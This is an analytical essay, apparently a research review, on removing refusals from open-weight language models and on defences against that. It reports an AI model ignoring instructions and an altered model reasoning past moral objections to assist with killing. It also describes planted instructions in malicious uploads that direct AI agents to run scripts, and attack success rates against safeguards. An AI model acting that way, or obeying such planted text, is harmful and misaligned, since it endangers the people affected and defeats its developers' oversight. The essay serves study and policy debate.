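Circuit breakers scored an average of 0.563 across the eight models, compared with 0.391 for ReFAT and 0.469 for no defence. ReFAT did worse than no defence on five of the eight. In Qwen2.5-7B, it barely reduced harm after a basic form of refusal removal, from 0.801 to 0.734, and it raised harm from 0.101 to 0.528 when the attacker supplied the first words of the reply.

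These results are much worse than those in Yu's paper, but the comparison has its own weaknesses. Brugere's team was testing a rival method and ran every defence at its published default settings, which may not suit the models they used. Tuning the settings on one model improved most of the defences they tried, some by a lot. Together, this suggests that ReFAT's benefits don't reliably carry over to new models without more work.

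Their own method, INSEP, scored 0.799. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart along the difference of means. The measure that it reduces is

$$d=\frac{(\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{harmful}}+\sigma^2_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where the μ's are the average projections of the two groups and the σ²'s are their variances. If the averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, then *d* = 16/2 = 8. Moving the averages to 3.5 and 3 lowers *d* to 0.125. Other parts of the loss make the model keep refusing and answering as before, so refusal has to depend on something that this direction doesn't capture.

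INSEP hasn't been tested against a fully adaptive attack either. The researchers used attack prompts that largely overlapped with its training data, and they did not test harmful fine-tuning or an attacker who optimises a new direction for the defended model. This matters because a related defence, which adds a decoy signal for attackers to remove instead of the real one, fails 65% of the time against attacks that estimate the direction again, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026).

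Hiding the difference between harmful and harmless requests could also weaken the operator's own detectors, such as Latent Guard. A trained probe might still find the difference in another direction, but Brugere's team did not test this.

### Resisting further training

Someone with a model's weights can also retrain it on harmful examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to prepare models for this with a method called TAR. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeats four steps:

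1. Simulate an attacker who fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data.
2. Measure how safe the copy is after the attack.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would leave its copy safer.
4. Correct the original model on ordinary text so that it stays useful.

The measure used in the second step mattered. For dangerous knowledge, the researchers trained the attacked copy to be uncertain, spreading its probability over many possible next words, which eventually disrupted the whole simulated attack. When the goal was instead to make the attacker's predictions as wrong as possible, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of the attack, and the attacker then recovered.

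The researchers tested TAR on refusal and on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. For the knowledge tests, they used up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, many of which had not appeared in training. Some of these attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR, so the test was partly adaptive. TAR resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and did far better than 12 other safeguards at similar levels of general ability.

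Tamirisa and colleagues limited their claim to attackers who fine-tune the model with a modest computing budget, so it didn't cover attacks that involve no training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known attacks of this kind, one of them refusal removal, on models with defences against harmful fine-tuning. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The models still had the harmful knowledge from pretraining, and the attacks only had to make them use it.

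Kuo's team proposed a defence that trains the model against simulated refusal removal. *Fool's Gold* notes that variants of the attack still got past this defence 49–68% of the time in the team's own tests. It also reports that fine-tuning remains the most effective kind of attack in broader comparisons, and that existing defences weaken when the attack varies.

*Fool's Gold* therefore assumes that refusal removal will succeed. Its defence makes the model give the attacker deceptive answers once refusals are removed. This could make the attack less useful, but it might also mislead people who remove refusals for legitimate research.

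### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Developers can also keep dangerous information out of a model by filtering the relevant documents out of its pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes for building tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Removing refusals from such a model may make it answer, but it can't add facts the model never learned, so an attacker would have to supply them.

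Filtering therefore depends less than the other methods on whoever runs the model. It needs no detector and doesn't rely on a direction in the activations that someone could suppress. But the developer has to decide to filter before pretraining, and can't add filtering to a model that people have already downloaded. Filtering too broadly could also make the model worse at legitimate biology or chemistry.

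Filtering works best for harms that depend on specialised knowledge, such as making a biological weapon. It does little to prevent harassment or scam messages, which a model can write with ordinary language and general knowledge. It also can't stop a user from putting a dangerous document into the prompt and asking for help with it. In those cases the model still has to recognise the harm and refuse.

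## Does the method help attackers more than defenders?

People can remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, and many have. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags advertising missing safeguards. This figure doesn't measure how many people use the models. The tags don't show how each uploader removed the refusals, so we can't tell how many of these models were made with help from research on refusal directions.

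Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may do all of these things even if its uploader intended it for something else, so the policy doesn't clearly cover most of these uploads. In early October the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which its uploader had openly marketed for cyberattacks. A second version from the same uploader stayed up, although users must accept conditions to download it. The uploader reports that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model marketed for attacks and left others. If the decision depends on a model's description, an uploader can satisfy the policy by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

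These models can also harm the people who download them. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes five malicious uploads, at least four of which advertised missing safeguards in their names. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three carried hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but another download service still offered one of the files, and its page showed 173 downloads.

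### Selling models that don't refuse

At the end of August 2026, a startup in Palo Alto launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). The company markets it for work that other models refuse, such as offensive security, testing AI agents, and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). A spokesperson said the company's models would still not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

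The sellers' case rests partly on over-refusal. After Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, many customers complained that it refused harmless requests about cybersecurity and biology. These complaints had some basis, since the company later loosened the model's biology safeguards. Refusals can also hinder defenders. In July, Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 against an attacker after a commercial frontier model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is a good argument for giving defenders more than one model, but a weaker one for offering a model that refuses almost nothing.

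Developers can also serve security testers by controlling who gets access. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. However, independent testers and small firms, to whom an unrestricted model is most useful, may not be able to join such a programme.

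One critic of the startup, the investor Ejaaz Amahadeen, predicted that its success would lead to a grey market in altered copies of mainstream models. Another, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that US companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation.

When the startup launched its model, no US federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. A voluntary framework introduced in August asks the biggest developers to submit new models for a government check before release, but all open-source models are exempt, according to Wright (2026) in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*. Wright also writes that technology leaders at a White House summit on September 29 signed a document saying that AI companies should police themselves, and that President Trump reportedly described the document as "morally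 binding". In July, the administration was reportedly considering a ban on domestic use of Chinese open models. Such a ban would be a poor way to address refusal removal, because it would cover unaltered Chinese models but not altered American ones.

### Availability, capability and harm

Much of the evidence on altered models consists of download pages and high scores on hacking tests, and neither indicates that anyone has been harmed.

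There is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 can carry out cyberattacks. In Anthropic's tests, it built a complete working attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that on a set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4%, Mythos Preview in 6%, and GLM-5.2 in none. Stokel-Walker takes the Chrome result as a sign that the danger is not hypothetical. But Anthropic ran these tests in isolated environments, against targets that existed only for testing. The security research firm Irregular also used simulations, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of its 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

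Government evaluators have mostly asked similar questions. Britain's AI Security Institute compared GLM-5.2 and another recent open model with closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open models' cyber abilities matched those of frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation rated the model's cyber abilities as similar to those of a Claude model from February, and its performance on safeguards and security as mixed. These results suggest what attackers could do with open models, but they don't measure what they have done.

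Anthropic expects both governments and private groups to do real damage with models of this kind. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied on October 6 that more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

One month is a short time, though, and misuse of a downloaded model is hard to detect. In September Anthropic reported several attempts over the previous eight months to use Claude to develop biological weapons or software for conventional weapons. It knew about them because it runs the model and can examine the traffic. The same requests to a downloaded model would leave no record with any provider, so public reports will tend to understate the misuse of open models relative to hosted ones.

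Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would not show that removing refusals contributed to it. Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, only some of which changed the weights. An attacker might have gotten the same help from the original model with a well-chosen prompt. Altered models make strong tools easy to get, but we can't estimate from the evidence how much harm removing refusals has added.

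### The argument that attackers gain more

Critics of this research can argue as follows:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can find its refusal direction.
2. Suppressing that direction costs the model little of its ability.
3. Most defences work only if the person running the model wants them to.
4. The research therefore helps attackers more than defenders.

The first premise is close to true. Arditi and colleagues found such directions in 13 models in 2024, and the same approach worked in 2026 on GLM-5.3, a much more capable model. The original GLM-5.3 scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. After Anthropic's researchers removed its refusals, it scored 3%, 2% and 12%. "Anyone" is an exaggeration, because working with a model of that size takes skill and expensive hardware. But only one person has to do it, and everyone else can then download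 the modified model.

The second premise also held for GLM-5.3. Anthropic found no significant loss of capability, and the startup makes the same claim for its own version, though it has an obvious interest in doing so. But the smaller reasoning models that Yamaguchi's team tested lost some capability.

A moderate loss may not matter much to an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose a model builds a working attack in 12% of attempts, and removing its refusals cuts this by a third, to 8%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten falls from

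$$1-0.88^{10}\approx 72\% \qquad\text{to}\qquad 1-0.92^{10}\approx 57\%.$$

The loss would matter more in a long task where one error ruins everything, or where each failure might alert the victim.

The third premise is true of detectors, classifiers and steering, all of which an operator can switch off. Hall similarly says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the popularity of Chinese open-weight models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. The premise is less true of defences that developers build into the weights. Training that makes refusals harder to remove works to some extent, but nobody has shown that it reliably withstands an adaptive attack. Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data is the main exception.

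Together, the three premises show that attackers can defeat refusals in open-weight models, but not that they can do so because of the research. To establish that, we need to know what attackers could do without the research.

### What fine-tuning already made possible

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (2024), the blog post that announced the result before the paper came out, argued that publishing the method introduced no new risk. Earlier work had already shown that people could cheaply undo safety training by fine-tuning a chat model on harmful examples. Developers had also released the base version of every chat model in the study, so anyone could already get a version with no safety training.

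The argument about fine-tuning remains strong. A determined group could have fine-tuned GLM-5.3 to comply even if nobody had ever found a refusal direction, and *Fool's Gold* reports that fine-tuning is still the most effective kind of attack.

The point about base models is weaker because it applies only when a developer releases the base version, and a base model is a poor substitute for a chat model. An altered chat model loses only its tendency to refuse and keeps the training that makes it a capable assistant, so it is considerably more useful to someone who wants help with a long, technical attack.

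The researchers also acknowledged that their method was simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning, so we should ask how much ease and cost matter. Vonk puts the price of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. An intelligence agency or an established criminal group could easily afford that. The price might deter someone acting alone, but only the first person has to pay it. If that person uploads the result and a thousand others use it, the cost averages about $1.20 per user. They still need hardware that can run the model, which is one reason a company selling access to an altered model can reach people whom a free download does not.

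Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he too distinguishes that from offering altered models to everyone.

An easier method therefore most affects the supply of altered models. Uploaders can alter more models, and sooner after each release. In mid-August Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and the startup was selling its altered version by the end of the month. Fine-tuning could have produced many of the same models, but probably fewer of them, and later. Nobody knows how much of the supply depends on refusal directions, because nobody has compared the two methods among the models people upload.

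How easy the method is to use also affects which countermeasures are worth trying. Removing altered models from a popular platform can stop people who would use a ready-made copy but would not make one. They outnumber the attackers with time and money, whom removal won't stop, and many of them have little technical skill.

### The argument that defenders gain more

Supporters of the research mainly argue that developers can use knowledge of how models recognise harm and refuse requests to build detectors and sturdier training, and that exposing fragile refusals gives developers a reason to repair them. Their argument assumes, without saying so, that the repairs reach the models attackers use.

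The first reason is partly right, but the finding that refusals can be removed led more directly to sturdier training than to detectors. The training methods ReFAT and INSEP both depend on knowing about the refusal direction. Google's and Anthropic's detectors are probes that read activations, as the refusal studies do, but they don't need a refusal direction, and both companies could have built them even if nobody had published a way to remove refusals. This weakens the argument, because detectors are better tested than the training methods and companies already use them.

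GLM-5.3 offers a test of whether publishing a weakness leads developers to fix it. By August 2026, researchers had been publishing on the fragility of refusals for more than two years. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was concerned enough about its model's hacking ability to delay the release while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

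Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the screening and the monitoring, so only the third measure is certain to come with the download. Anthropic's researchers then removed most of the released model's refusals, even though the developer had paid attention to the problem and spent time on it. One case doesn't settle the matter, and Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's. Still, the failure was large, and it agrees with academic tests of other open models.

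Developers do respond in other ways. Another Chinese lab, Moonshot, opened an internal investigation after outside researchers got two of its Kimi models to give instructions for making biological weapons. An investigation is a start, but it doesn't change copies that people have already downloaded.

The main difficulty with comparing open-weight models to open-source software is that finding a weakness in refusals is less likely to lead to a fix that people install. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open weights are better suited to effective safeguards because a broad community of researchers and developers can examine them. In ordinary software, finding a flaw often shows how to fix it, and users have a reason to install the fix because the flaw endangers them. Researchers know that refusals are fragile but don't yet have a dependable remedy. Even if they had one,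 the person who would have to install the sturdier version may want the refusals gone, and an attacker can keep the old one.

Companies on both sides of this dispute have commercial interests. Nvidia is buying Hugging Face and sells the chips on which people run open models, while Anthropic earns money from closed models. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can repeat the before-and-after tests, so they are easier to check than either company's broader claims about openness.

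Repairing the next model can still help if the older one loses its value to attackers. According to the British institute's figures, the best open models are only a few months behind the closed ones at hacking, so a model that is dangerous today may be unremarkable in two years. Defenders can use that time to fix the software that such a model could attack. This strategy suits hacking because patches make old attacks useless, whereas instructions for making a weapon do not go out of date in the same way.

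### Who runs the model

The first argument is strongest for downloaded models and the second for hosted ones. A company that hosts a model holds the weights, can read every activation, and can improve its detectors without asking its users. It can also close accounts, whereas nobody can withdraw a model once it has been downloaded, as MIT Technology Review points out in coverage summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026).

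Outsiders can't remove a hosted model's refusals by altering its weights. They might try wordings on it that weaken refusal in an open model, but they would still have to get past the host's classifiers. Fasano and colleagues report that the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Part of that difference comes from attackers' lack of access to Claude's weights, not from better training. The comparison fairly measures what attackers can do with each product, but it doesn't show that Claude's refusals would survive if someone had the weights.

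A stolen copy of a closed model would have no more protection than a downloaded open model, because the host's filters and account controls would be gone and only the model's training would remain. For hosted models, refusal research therefore favours defenders as long as the weights stay secret.

Where the model runs is only a rough guide to whether the operator wants the safeguards to work, which matters more. The Palo Alto startup can sell access to a model on its own servers, but it aims to answer requests that others refuse. It could still use detectors to enforce its own limits, such as the one on child sexual abuse material, and they might work well for that. A hospital that downloads an open model, on the other hand, may keep the refusals and add a classifier, so it benefits from the research much as Google does.

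A government can do little about an individual who alters a model at home. It can more easily require a business that sells access to a model to screen requests or check who its customers are, and it can ask large platforms to apply their policies consistently. Such rules would have to allow security testing, perhaps through verified access, and they would not affect an attacker who already has a copy of the model.

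### Misuse and the model's own aims

So far, the concern has been users who make harmful requests. Alignment also covers what a model does on its own, such as deceiving its operator or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, and refusals do little to prevent this. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which a model can do without a harmful request from anyone.

Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily give it harmful aims. The developer of one widely used removal tool told Stokel-Walker that removal turns a model into "an answering machine", and an example in Anthropic's report supports a version of this. Wright describes how the altered GLM-5.3, asked to help the user "kill people", reasoned about why it should not, then set those concerns aside and decided to assist. The model could still represent the moral objection, but the objection no longer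 determined its answer. This fits the earlier evidence that models keep a signal of harm when they comply, though it is only one example and the written reasoning may not reflect everything that led to the answer.

If a small change can remove refusal but leave the model's reasoning about harm in place, safety training may have taught the model to refuse when it recognizes harm without making it care about the harm in any deeper way. A high refusal rate may therefore be poor evidence of good values.

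The balance between attackers and defenders changes when the concern is a model's own aims. The developer has the weights and wants the safeguards to work, so the third premise of the attackers' argument no longer applies. Outsiders also gain little from a direction that tracks deception or sycophancy in someone else's hosted model. Developers can use contrastive pairs to look for such traits, and Anthropic's persona vectors helped prevent some unwanted traits from developing during fine-tuning.

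Finding bad traits in a model is technically difficult. Many of the relevant attributes may not have a usable direction, and Aamir and Bin Adil found none for capitulation in two small models. Developers also have to avoid training a model to look good on the detector. INSEP hides the difference between harmful and harmless requests to frustrate attackers, and training could hide a bad trait from a simple probe in the same way. Defenders have the most to gain from this use, but there is less evidence that it has helped them much than there is for catching misuse.

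The two goals can also conflict. Researchers who study whether a monitor catches bad behaviour need models that will behave badly, so a model that refuses is of little use to them. Removing refusals in a closed laboratory can therefore help with alignment, and researchers can do this without publishing the altered weights.

### Whether to publish

In 2024, the researchers had reasons to publish beyond the claim that doing so added no new risk. They wanted their result to inform decisions about whether to release the weights of more powerful models, and to motivate sturdier safety training. The first aim now looks like the stronger reason. A government or company may approve a release because it wrongly believes the model's refusals will keep working afterward, and an accurate measurement can correct that belief even if nobody knows how to repair the model. Secrecy would also have left outside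 researchers unable to test developers' claims, while well-funded attackers could have found the method themselves.

The case against publishing has become stronger as models have improved. The 13 models in the original study could not do much damage in 2024, whereas GLM-5.3 nearly matches a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. The method also works on this stronger model, and defences have not kept pace. Publication also can't be undone. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits of models without safeguards do not outweigh the risks, and that whoever releases such a model loses control of it (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*).

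Flick's objection is about altered models and applies less to the research behind them. Policymakers can learn what they need to know from a statement that a model's refusals fell from 90% to 3%, and that statement gives an attacker little practical help. A full procedure helps other researchers check the result, but it also shortens the work for people who want to misuse it. Finished weights can be used without expertise, and they add almost nothing to what the measurement has already shown. Researchers can publish the measurement, share the procedure with care, and keep the weights private. This would not have prevented the present supply of altered models, because the general idea is simple enough for others to rebuild from a description, but it might slow the spread of improvements that defeat newer defences.

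There are also reasons to keep some models adjustable. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they can prevent a concentration of power, and that argument is weaker if only the original developer can decide what a model will discuss. Woodward worries about mass distribution but accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

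Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about altered models, and has called for research into a middle way between models that the developer fully controls and models with almost no restrictions. Users could then adapt a model without removing all of its safeguards. The conditional steering methods let an operator adjust refusal by subject to some extent, but they depend on the operator choosing to keep the remaining limits, which anyone with the weights can still remove.
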